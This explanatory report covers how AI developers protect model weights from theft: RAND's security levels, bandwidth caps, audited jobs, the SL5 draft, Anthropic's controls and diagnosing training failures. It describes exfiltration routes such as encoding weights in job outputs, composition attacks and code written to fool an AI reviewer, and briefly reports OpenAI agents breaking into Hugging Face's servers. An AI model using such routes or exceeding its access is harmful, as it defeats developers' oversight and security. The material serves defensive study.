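# Machine learning engineering tasks that seem to require raw access to model weights

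## What is raw access to model weights, and why restrict it?

An AI model's weights, also called its parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights, the code that runs them, and large enough computers can run the model, so a copy of the weights is in practice a copy of the model. Raw access means being able to read the weights with any code one chooses, and therefore to copy them.

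Some leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, offer their strongest models only as an online service and try to keep the weights inside their own systems. Their staff still have to work on those weights. Engineers diagnose failed training runs, move models onto new chips, compress them and speed up the code that serves them. Safety teams test whether safeguards survive further training, and interpretability researchers study the parameters to explain what the model does. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability, give the user full access to the weights. The number of people a developer must trust with a copy depends largely on how much of this work needs full access and how much could be done with narrower access.

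### Weights, tensors and checkpoints

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It passes each token through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the multipliers. Developers store them in arrays called tensors. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Base*, whose weights anyone can download, has 61 layers. Sixty of them contain 384 small sub-networks called "experts", and each layer uses eight of them for any one token. Each expert consists of three tensors of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million weights in total. Together, the experts in all 60 layers contain a little over one trillion weights, which is nearly the whole model.

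The space those numbers take up depends on how precisely the developer stores each one. At 16 bits, or two bytes, a trillion weights occupy 2 terabytes (TB). inclusionAI's *Ling-1T*, a trillion-parameter model available for download under the permissive MIT licence, runs in either a 16-bit or an 8-bit format and so takes 2 TB or 1 TB. Moonshot stores Kimi K2 in an 8-bit format. Models of this size are no longer unusual. Mistral (2026), for example, lists its open-weight Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters. Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to NVIDIA (2026), but its source files total only 1,453.8 GiB by the count in *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026), a user's conversion of the model. This is about 1.56 TB, or four and a half bits per weight.

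Training requires the optimizer's stored data as well as the weights. An optimizer is the program that adjusts each weight after every batch of data. Adam, a common optimizer, stores two running averages for every weight, one of the recent gradients (which indicate which way to move the weight) and one of their squares. Engineers periodically save the weights and the optimizer's data in a checkpoint so that a run can restart after a failure. With the weight and both averages stored at 32 bits, each parameter takes 12 bytes. On that basis, the 166.7-billion-parameter example in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) comes to 1,863 GiB, or about 2 TB. A trillion parameters would take 12 TB.

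Other counts differ depending on what the snapshot includes and which optimizer is used. *TierCheck* (2026) puts a full snapshot at 14 bytes per parameter because it also includes the 16-bit working copy of the weights. *LLMTailor* (2026) puts it at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model, which is also at least 14 bytes per parameter. The size formula in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) has three high-precision values per parameter under AdamW, a variant of Adam, but only two under Muon, which Moonshot used for Kimi K2. With Muon, the 12 TB falls to 8 TB.

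Dropping the optimizer's part of a checkpoint saves space, but a run that resumes without it can have large spikes or noisy updates, according to *LLMTailor*. A restart from a complete checkpoint can be exact. In a 16-processor test in *LoopTitan* (2026), four training steps followed by four resumed ones reproduced eight uninterrupted steps with zero error in all 103 model tensors and all 309 optimizer tensors.

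Someone who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimizer's averages, and the weights, rounded to 16 bits, take up a sixth of the 12 TB. Every full checkpoint contains the weights, so saving checkpoints to recover from crashes also means repeatedly writing out the complete model.

### Why a copy is worse than misuse through a service

A company that runs its own model can watch what people do with it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which Anthropic found that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Each of those steps depended on the requests passing through Anthropic's machines.

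Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on machines they control, as Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND report, pointed out in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Monitoring of the developer's service no longer matters, he argued, because the thief does not use the service, and further training can remove any refusals that the developer trained into the model. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which is the main expense. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while a finished model costs less than half a cent to run for each thousand tokens it produces. Any organisation that can rent servers can get the hardware. inclusionAI's example set-up for Ling-1T uses 32 processors in four machines, and SGLang's guide for a successor model, *Ling-2.5-1T*,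 gives a minimum of two machines.

The developer also can't take back a leaked copy of the weights. Banning an account ends one person's misuse, but a leaked file can keep spreading to other people. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

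Nevo partly accepted the objection that the harm from stolen weights fades as better models appear. He thought it had some force for rivalry between countries or companies, though even there a theft might give an attacker years of advantage. He rejected it for catastrophic misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a stronger one.

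A second objection comes from defenders of open weights, and it has some force. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, the company investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on closed ones had mistaken its analysis for an attack. But the letter concerns models that developers choose to publish, which RAND leaves out of its scope because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. Open models do reduce what a thief gains by stealing a guarded one, and the gain shrinks as they get closer to the guarded models in capability. Moonshot itself says that Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

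### RAND's five security levels

No single standard defines adequate security, because attackers' capabilities vary so much. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it.

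| Level | Attackers it should stop | A measure for the weights that it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encryption where possible, and a log of access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central storage sites, and no direct reading of the weights even by authorised staff |
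| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on the rate at which data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 to be out of anyone's reach. Outsiders can't easily establish where companies stand now. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force working towards SL5, estimated in her talk *Security* that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while some seemed much lower. She stressed that this was her own guess, and it is now more than a year old. She also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which falls short even of SL2 by RAND's benchmark.

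Some of RAND's advice affects engineering work. RAND recommends centralizing copies of the weights, because securing one system doesn't help if a forgotten copy is on a less secure one. A developer may keep separate copies for training, research and the public service, but researchers should not be able to make more. RAND also recommends reducing the number of people with access. At SL3, it suggests limits of 100 people who may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 who may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 who may make copies.

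Nevo's interview contains the arithmetic behind such small numbers. Suppose 50 employees have full read access, and the chief executive is 98 percent sure that any given one of them won't leak the weights. If their conduct is independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. With 20 people it is 67 percent. The 98 percent is only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out both the deterrent effect of monitoring and the chance that one attacker compromises several people together. Even so, it shows why careful hiring is not enough on its own. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to cut access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

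RAND's third recommendation eases that dispute. RAND advises hardening the interfaces, the programs through which people reach the weights, so that someone can work with a model without being able to copy it. Far more people can then have access.

### How size helps the defender

Model weights are much larger than most secrets. Thiergart observed that a valuable training method may be a couple of lines of code, and RAND notes that an engineer can leave with a model's architecture memorized. Nobody can memorize a trillion numbers, and the size of the weights lets a developer make them harder to steal by limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold them.

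Suppose that all the machines allowed to read the weights sit in one isolated zone, a weight enclave, and the developer caps its total outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second. This illustrative rate is slow by the standards of home broadband. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, so a thief using the whole connection would need 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, to send them out.

| What leaves, for one trillion parameters | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
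|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 46 days |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 93 days |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 185 days |
| Checkpoint with Muon, 32 bits | 8 TB | 741 days |
| Checkpoint with Adam, 32 bits | 12 TB | 1,111 days |

During those months the theft would crowd out legitimate traffic, and monitoring would have time to catch it. Inside the data centre, the size of the weights offers no protection. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports saving a full 923 GB checkpoint to a training machine's own disks in about 70 seconds, and at that rate 2 TB takes two and a half minutes. The delay comes entirely from the limited bandwidth out of the data centre, so a copy on a laptop, a disk carried out by hand or an unmetered link that someone opened for an urgent repair removes it.

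A limit of 1 megabit per second is also loose, since it lets out nearly 4 TB a year, enough for two full copies of the weights. RAND suggests much tighter limits. For a server on which researchers run their own code, it suggests a yearly total below 1 percent of the size of the weights, and gives the example of an output channel limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, which would take about 570 years to send 2 TB. At SL4, a hardware limit caps the total across all connections at about 5 percent of the weights per year.

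These margins are smaller than they look. A thief could take a smaller, less precise copy, as the 4-bit row of the table suggests, and in a mixture-of-experts model even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the real one, which cuts 185 days to less than three weeks. Another of its examples is a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher, on up to 50 accounts. That looks safe for one account, but an attacker who controlled all 50 could remove 600 GB in a year, more than a complete 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model, so the cap on the total has to override the personal quotas.

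RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are practical, which seems to depend on what the machines are used for. A yearly cap of 5 percent of 2 TB is 100 GB, or about 3 kilobytes a second, which is roughly 800 tokens of plain text. Eight customers receiving 100 tokens a second each would use it up, so a popular service could not stay under the cap without a great deal of ingenuity. A research server could, because its users mostly want charts, error messages and summary figures.

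### Four forms of access

Some kinds of access fall between a public chat window and an open weights file, and it helps to sort them by who writes the code that uses the weights and what output the user gets back.

The narrowest form of access lets the user send inputs to the model and receive only its outputs, perhaps with the model's scores for each possible next token. The weights stay where they are, but some leakage remains possible. RAND's list of attack routes includes training an imitation on a model's answers.

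A mediated tool is a fixed program that works on the weights for a user and returns only a defined, limited output. RAND's example for researchers who adapt a model by further training is a pair of functions. One takes a numerical version of the input and returns the results of the model's final layer. The other takes the corrections for that layer and returns the corrections for the input. Such tools are harder to design than they look, because limited outputs can still leak the weights. A function that returns a single weight by its position could expose a whole model if someone called it a trillion times. RAND's subtler example is a tool that runs the model with a loss function (the formula that scores its errors) chosen by the user and returns the score. Because the loss function is itself code, an engineer can write one that returns a piece of the weights as the score.

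In an audited job, the user writes code and colleagues review it. The code runs where the weights are, the system logs it, and only output that has passed a check comes back. RAND's nearest equivalent relies less on review and more on a cap on how much data can leave the secure environment, where authorised staff may run whatever they like. Review and the cap complement each other, because a reviewer can miss a hidden leak and the cap limits how much data it can release.

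Raw access, the widest form, lets the user read any value with any code and puts no limit on the output. At SL3, RAND accepts this only on a computer or network without outside connections, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. An engineer there can copy the files, but the copies stay in the room, and the engineer can carry out very little on paper or in memory. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, though it costs more and is hard to extend to many people.

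### Four questions for every task

To decide which form a piece of engineering work needs, one can ask four things about it.

Tasks differ in how much of the weights they must read. Some depend only on the names and shapes of the tensors, so stand-in weights (random numbers in arrays of the right shape) would work. Others involve a single layer or expert, and others involve every value.

If a program won't need to change, a security team can examine it once, certify it and offer it as a mediated tool. If an engineer rewrites it after every result, each version needs a review, and the delay becomes the main problem. At SL4, RAND recommends at least 24 hours between a proposed change to the code that guards the weights and its approval, so that several people can see the change first. A similar wait for every new script would be too slow for someone trying to rescue a stalled training run.

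The size of a task's output is separate from how much the task reads. A program that computes a checksum, a short fingerprint for confirming that a file is intact, reads all 2 TB and returns 32 bytes. A program that rewrites the weights in a new format returns about as much as it reads, so its result has to stay inside the enclave.

Programs do much of the work on weights, and the engineer needs to know only whether it succeeded. Sometimes a researcher does have to look at the values, notice something odd and decide where to look next, but even that may require much less than raw access. At 16 bits per value, a display of 10,000 values is only 20 kilobytes, so a researcher could view twenty of them an hour under an output limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. A single tensor from one of Kimi K2's experts is about 29 megabytes at the same precision and would take about three days to copy out under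 that limit.

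## How can work be done on weights that nobody may copy?

Audited jobs let engineers run code on weights that they can't read directly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for most of the steps in such a job, and Anthropic already applies some similar rules to its own staff.

### An audited job from start to finish

Suppose an engineer wants to know how many weights in a model the size of Kimi K2 are close enough to zero that the developer could drop them to save memory. Kimi K2's experts contain 69,120 tensors (60 layers of 384 experts, with three tensors each), and the engineer wants the share of near-zero weights in each.

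The engineer writes the program on an ordinary computer, using stand-in weights. A list of tensor names and shapes is enough to generate random numbers in the right layout, and a version with two layers instead of 61 fits on one server. Running the program on the stand-ins exposes most bugs, such as a misspelt tensor name or a step that uses too much memory. The engineer can also check the arithmetic by choosing the stand-in values. If they set a tenth of the entries in one tensor to zero and give the rest large values, a program that measures the share of near-zero weights should report 10 percent for that tensor. Stand-ins can't reveal problems in the real weights, such as a tensor that a failed save has filled with invalid values.

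A colleague then reads the program to check which files it opens, whether it tries to use a network, and whether anything it writes out could carry weight values. The review must also cover the libraries that the program calls, since fifty lines of new code may depend on millions of lines of old code. After testing, the developer signs the program. A digital signature is a short code computed from a file's exact bytes with a secret key. The machines that hold the weights check the signature with a matching public key and run only files that pass, so the engineer can't swap in another version after the review. This check doesn't catch problems that the reviewer missed.

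Permission to run the program is a separate decision. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Thiergart and colleagues propose that two people authorise any operation on the weights, at least one of them a custodian from the highest of five levels of staff vetting. They suggest enforcing this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can unlock anything alone.

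In Sella Nevo's illustration, each of 50 employees has a 98 percent chance of not leaking the weights. The chance that at least one would leak them is 64 percent, but the chance that at least two would is only 26 percent, which helps to show the value of requiring a second person's approval. If the system also picks the approver at random, a dishonest engineer will get an honest approver 98 times out of 100. The US standards agency NIST's catalogue of controls, which Thiergart and colleagues build on, recommends that organisations consider rotating these duties to make collusion harder. These probabilities don't account for honest approvers who grant a dishonest engineer's request because it seems plausible.

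The job runs on a machine that can read the weights but has no route to outside networks, and it can write only to a holding area. Nobody logs in to watch. Error messages also count as output, because they often include the values that caused the problem. If the program crashes, the system therefore returns only the type of error and the line number, and the engineer uses the stand-ins to reproduce the fault. Each failed attempt means another round of review. With the 24-hour wait that RAND recommends for the most sensitive code, a bug that took 15 attempts to fix would take 15 days.

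Reviewers can avoid some of these rounds by approving a program together with a few settings. In this example, they could let the engineer choose the threshold for "near zero" from a list of ten values and rerun the signed program with a different threshold without asking again. The job is then close to a mediated tool. The settings have to be narrow, because a setting that accepts any formula would let the engineer submit new code.

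An automatic check verifies the type and size of the results, which limits how much weight data they can leak. Suppose the program should return the percentage of near-zero values in each of 69,120 tensors, rounded to a whole number. Each entry has 101 possible values and so takes fewer than 7 bits, which means the full table holds about 58 kilobytes of information. If the check accepted any 32-bit number instead, the table could hold 276 kilobytes, and a dishonest program could hide two 16-bit weights in every entry. Rejecting anything other than 69,120 whole numbers from 0 to 100 cuts the possible leak by almost four-fifths. Even if every entry carried stolen data, a thief would need about 35 million such jobs to copy 2 TB.

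Finally, the system logs the people involved, a fingerprint of the program, the tensors it read and the output it returned. Thiergart and colleagues want these logs to be tamper-evident. A common method is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that altering an old record leaves a mismatch. A security team can use the log to add up outputs that look harmless individually, such as hundreds of small results from jobs that each read a different slice of the same layer. Anthropic (2026) aims to have centralised records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and intends to search them with AI for signs of theft or sabotage.

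### A precedent in medical research

OpenSAFELY follows much the same plan. University of Oxford researchers and their partners built the platform during the Covid-19 pandemic to study the health records of patients in England. Its users write their analysis code on dummy data with the same structure as the real records. The platform runs the code where the records are, and the users never see them. Every result has to wait for a person to check it before release.

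The checkers' work differs from what a weight enclave would need. In medicine, releasing a single number can be too much, because a table showing one patient with a rare disease in a small town may identify that patient. A single weight gives away nothing useful, so a developer can rely on size limits that would do little to protect health records. But a developer has to plan for an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service, whereas a medical researcher usually has no reason to smuggle records out. OpenSAFELY is good evidence that people can do serious research on data they never see, but much weaker evidence that checking outputs will stop a determined thief.

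### The SL5 draft

Thiergart's task force is a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 of its standard, dated March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The acknowledgements name the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement of the whole document, so the list doesn't show how those companies handle their own weights.

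The design has two kinds of zone. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, can cover several sites joined by encrypted links, but it has no connection to the internet or any other external network. Inside it are the weight enclaves, each within a single facility. Every system that directly reads a guarded model's weights belongs in an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues name four kinds of work this covers: training, inference (running the model to get answers), fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and mechanistic interpretability (studying the model's internal computations).

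Only software the developer has tested and signed may run in an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding environments there, meaning programs in which a person types a command, sees the result and types the next one. A slow approval matters little for a training run, which executes one program for weeks, but an interpretability researcher may want to change the code after every result and would have to wait for approval each time.

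In the looser outer zone, people and AI models can run code that has not had a full human review, as long as it stays in confined machines with few privileges. This arrangement suits the kind of developer that Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind, one whose models do much of its research. Such a developer earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it can afford to cut that model off from the internet. The model would design experiments inside the enclave, and the experiments would run outside.

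A hardware device at the edge of each enclave caps the rate at which data can leave. Because the cap doesn't depend on anyone noticing a theft, it still works if an attacker has evaded every other defence. Thiergart and colleagues write that it relies on guarded models being much larger than the outputs people need from them. Where that is false, they write, the developer needs other controls.

The assumption holds for the job that counts near-zero weights, whose output is about 35 million times smaller than the model. It is much less safe for small models. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter. An enclave with a yearly allowance of 100 GB, which is 5 percent of a 2 TB model, could leak six copies of that smaller model in a year. A developer that keeps models of different sizes in the same enclave would have to set the cap by the smallest one worth stealing.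 The assumption also fails for any job whose result is another set of weights, such as a compressed version of the model.

Developers can stay under the cap by processing data before it leaves the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning from its responses, combining results into summaries, or sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment and letting weaker models outside write the code. If a model writes 9,500 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, removing the reasoning cuts the traffic by 95 percent. Anyone who needs to read that reasoning, for instance to check for misbehavior, must then do so inside the enclave.

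Enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to one another over a network. Any transfer above the bandwidth cap has to travel on encrypted disks, which makes it hard to train one model across several sites. For a trillion-parameter model, a full set of gradients at 16 bits is 2 TB, which would take 185 days to send at 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues tentatively suggest exchanging disks daily for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but concede that geographically distributed training may prove infeasible. The disks also weaken the main defence, because the bandwidth cap does not protect weights on a disk in a van. Their safety depends on the encryption and the guards.

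Much of the draft is still undecided. It gives no figure for the cap, because the right figure depends on the model's size and the attacker the developer expects. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also don't know whether secure links between distant sites can withstand a state attacker. If they can't, more of the traffic would have to be carried on disks.

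### Isolating the chips from their host computers

Review and approval protect the weights from the person who wrote the job, but not from whoever controls the machines. AI accelerators, the chips that do a model's arithmetic, sit in servers where an ordinary processor, called the host, runs a standard operating system. The host loads the weights onto the accelerators and can normally read them back, so an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, could copy the weights without submitting a job.

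Thiergart and colleagues propose accelerators that protect data from their host machines. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant part of its own memory before decrypting them. After the computation, it finishes encrypting the results before restoring the host's access. If these steps happened in any other order, the host could briefly read unencrypted data.

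The sender also needs to know that the chip is genuine and running the right software. The manufacturer therefore builds a secret key into each accelerator. When the chip starts, it records which firmware (its built-in software) it has loaded and signs the record with the key. The sender checks the signature and the record before releasing the weights, a procedure called remote attestation. Since a large model is spread over many accelerators, the design also encrypts all data sent between them.

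Current chips don't meet these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the accelerator should control memory isolation and code verification itself, but in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators both depend on a protected area of the host's processor. Chip makers also leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against. An accelerator has to hold weights unencrypted while it computes with them, so an attacker who can open the chip may be able to read them. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the host's processor. Because new security features take years to develop, Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to press chip makers for them while the next chips are still being designed.

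### What review can't catch

A reviewer judges one program at a time, but some leaks appear only when someone combines the outputs of several programs. For example, one report might give the average salary in a department of 30 people, and another the average for the 29 who remain after one person leaves. A reviewer who saw only one report would have no reason to object, but anyone with both can work out the salary of the person who left.

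Thiergart and colleagues describe the same problem inside accelerators and call it a composition attack. A job on an accelerator consists of many small operations, and a hostile host could run permitted operations in an order nobody intended, so that together they reveal data that none reveals alone. Checking each operation doesn't solve this, because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly. With 200 approved operations, there are 40,000 possible sequences of two and 8 million of three, counting repeats. Thiergart and colleagues write that current accelerators have no mechanism for preventing such attacks.

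They suggest two defences. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved sequence. Or the developer could merge operations into larger units, verify each unit as a whole, and permit only those units, so that the host never has access to the intermediate results. Merging operations needs no help from chip makers but adds engineering work. Both defences seem best suited to work that repeats the same sequence many times. The task force lists as an open question whether either is practical for all four kinds of work inside the enclave.

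Reviewers also miss things in the code they read. To keep its engineers productive, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code designed to deceive an AI reviewer. Human reviewers can fail too, because they get tired of reading many small changes. If either kind of reviewer fails in the near-zero example, the output check still limits the leak to 58 kilobytes a run.

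### Anthropic's controls and prototype

Anthropic introduced many of its published controls in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, under a tier of protection called ASL-3 that is aimed mainly at attackers without state backing. Along with two-party approval, it began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and said that unusual traffic can trigger a block. Anthropic called this first version of the limits preliminary, but said that building them had already forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems. It also wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connections.

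Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a longer list of ten notable controls. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Technical rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter, and a stolen password or token should fail if the thief uses it from an unapproved network. Anthropic claims only that its limits on outbound data make the theft of several terabytes slower and easier to detect.

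The same report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 covers. Anthropic defines them as people who have standing access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. That includes the engineers whose work audited jobs are meant for. Two-party approval makes theft harder for a dishonest engineer, but by Anthropic's account its defences were not yet strong enough against such a person.

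Anthropic has also considered a more radical change, according to *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its earlier plans. A February list of candidate security projects included a trial in which all interaction with the company's models, including internal research and training, would go through programming interfaces, with no handling of raw weights. The trial would have directly tested how much work needs raw access. In April the company chose two other projects: a small mock-up of its main research workflows under extreme security, with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections, and a way to prove which model had produced a given output.

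In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of the mock-up from May 15 to September 30 so that its staff could work on broader security improvements. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. Two months earlier, Thiergart's task force had published a draft that depends on such networks. The positions are compatible because the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic thinks powerful AI may arrive before then.

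On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of both projects. It had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to find out how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. It had also looked at the systems that would take longest to adapt to working without outside connections, but had paid little attention to matching physical security. It planned to run inference systems in isolated environments soon and had begun to introduce other controls from its inventory into everyday use. Anthropic's update gives no figure for the productivity loss, which would help settle the dispute among RAND's experts about whether strict limits are workable.

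The second project, now called inference verification, produced a prototype that runs on Anthropic's live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. As part of the work, the company began signing all its internal traffic of model tokens, which has already exposed one rare, harmless fault. Verification detects tampering but doesn't prevent copying. Detecting tampering becomes more important once engineers can no longer inspect the weights and have to trust that a job ran on the model they asked for.

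Anthropic went further in November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It has also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safety and security measures. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

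## Can a failing training run be diagnosed without reading its tensors?

Slow approvals cost the most during training. A large run occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, and when it starts to fail, engineers want to find the cause at once. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek's figures for one of its models: 2.788 million accelerator-hours at a rental cost of $5.576 million, or $2 per accelerator-hour. At that price, leaving 10,000 accelerators idle for a day while someone reviews a diagnostic script costs $480,000.

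Public records of recent runs suggest that engineers find most faults from a few kilobytes of statistics. New kinds of faults are harder to find, mainly because someone has to write new code to detect them.

### What a loss spike is

In each training step, the model predicts every next token in a batch of text and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. The loss is a single number that measures the average error over the batch. In a healthy run, it falls quickly at first and then slowly, with a little noise. Most loss spikes, which are sudden rises in the loss, fade within a few steps, but some ruin the run.

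The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published its training logs for six open models with *K2-Horizon* (2026). To flag spikes, the team compares each step's loss, y, with m, the median loss over a trailing window of 1 percent of the run:

z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of recent losses from their running median, so z measures how unusual a step's loss is compared with recent losses. If the running median is 0.90 and MAD is 0.01, a loss of 0.98 gives a z of 5.4. A spike begins when z passes 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

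By this count, the team's largest model, with 375 billion parameters, had 376 spikes. About 59 percent of them occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded by restarting from an earlier checkpoint. In one of the worst spikes, near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18.

### How training becomes unstable

One well-documented cause of failure is attention scores that grow too large. These scores determine how much each token draws on the others. For a pair of tokens, an attention layer computes a query vector q from one and a key vector k from the other. The score, called an attention logit, is their dot product divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1 give shares of 73 and 27 percent. Scores of 20 and 10 give 99.995 and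 0.005 percent, so the layer draws almost entirely on one token, and the training signal that would correct the scores nearly vanishes. Because q and k both come from weight matrices, doubling both matrices quadruples the scores.

Query-key normalization, or QK-Norm, rescales both vectors before multiplying them:

score = norm(q) · norm(k) / √d, where norm(x) = x / √(average of x²)

Each rescaled vector has length √d, so no score can exceed √d, which is about 11 for vectors of 128 numbers. Many versions add a learned scale, which loosens the limit.

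Moonshot took another approach with Kimi K2. After each training step, the optimizer finds the largest score in each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) and computes r = min(t / largest score, 1), where t is a fixed threshold. It then multiplies the query weights by r^α and the key weights by r^(1−α), as the company's Kimi site explains. With a threshold of 100, a largest score of 400 and α at one half, the rule halves both sets of weights and returns the score to 100. According to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese commentary on Moonshot's report, 12.7 percent of heads triggered this rule at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterward. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, according to the abstract of Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025).

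Scores can also grow too large in the model's last layer, which rates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) traces a particularly expensive kind of failure to this layer. Adam, the optimizer described earlier, slowly pushes all of these scores in the same direction. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities. But models usually train in a 16-bit format that can't represent odd numbers between 256 and 512. If scores of 2 and 3 both rise by 300, the computer has to store 303 as 302 or 304, so the gap between the two scores changes from 1 to 0 or 2.

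Chen and colleagues trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the usual amount for their size. Some runs looked healthy for most of that time, then permanently deteriorated. In tests on 28-million-parameter models, lower precision in the last layer made the failure happen earlier, and 32-bit precision prevented it. A common remedy, z-loss, adds a penalty to the loss when the model's output scores drift away from zero.

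The optimizer can cause trouble by itself. With g for a weight's gradient, and m and v for Adam's running averages of g and of its square, each step changes the weight w as follows (leaving out a correction that matters only early in training):

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.001 for a long time and suddenly jumps to 0.1. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m rises about elevenfold while √v only roughly triples, so the weight moves about 3.3 times as far as usual. If many weights do this together, the model can change abruptly. With β₂ = 0.95, √v immediately rises about 22-fold, and the step is about half the usual size.

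*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes this pattern in a model of about 10 million parameters. Before each of seven spikes, v shrank steadily and then jumped. In a model of 187 million parameters, lowering β₂ made spikes rarer.

Spikes can also come from the shape of the loss. In a model with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, every pair with a product of 1 minimizes the loss, but the curvature there is w₁² + w₂², so some minima are sharper than others. If the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. A learning rate of 0.15 is stable near (1, 1), where multiplying it by the curvature gives 0.3, and unstable near (4, ¼), where the result is 2.4. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists whether this mechanism or another explains the spikes in large runs as an open question.

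Engineers often suspect the data, since a batch of garbled text can produce a huge gradient. Chen and colleagues tested this in runs with short spikes. They skipped the batches that set off spikes and restored the optimizer's earlier state, but the spikes came back later. Ignoring the 0.2 percent of tokens with the highest loss hid the spikes, but the model learned less well. The bad batches seem to have triggered spikes in a model that was already fragile.

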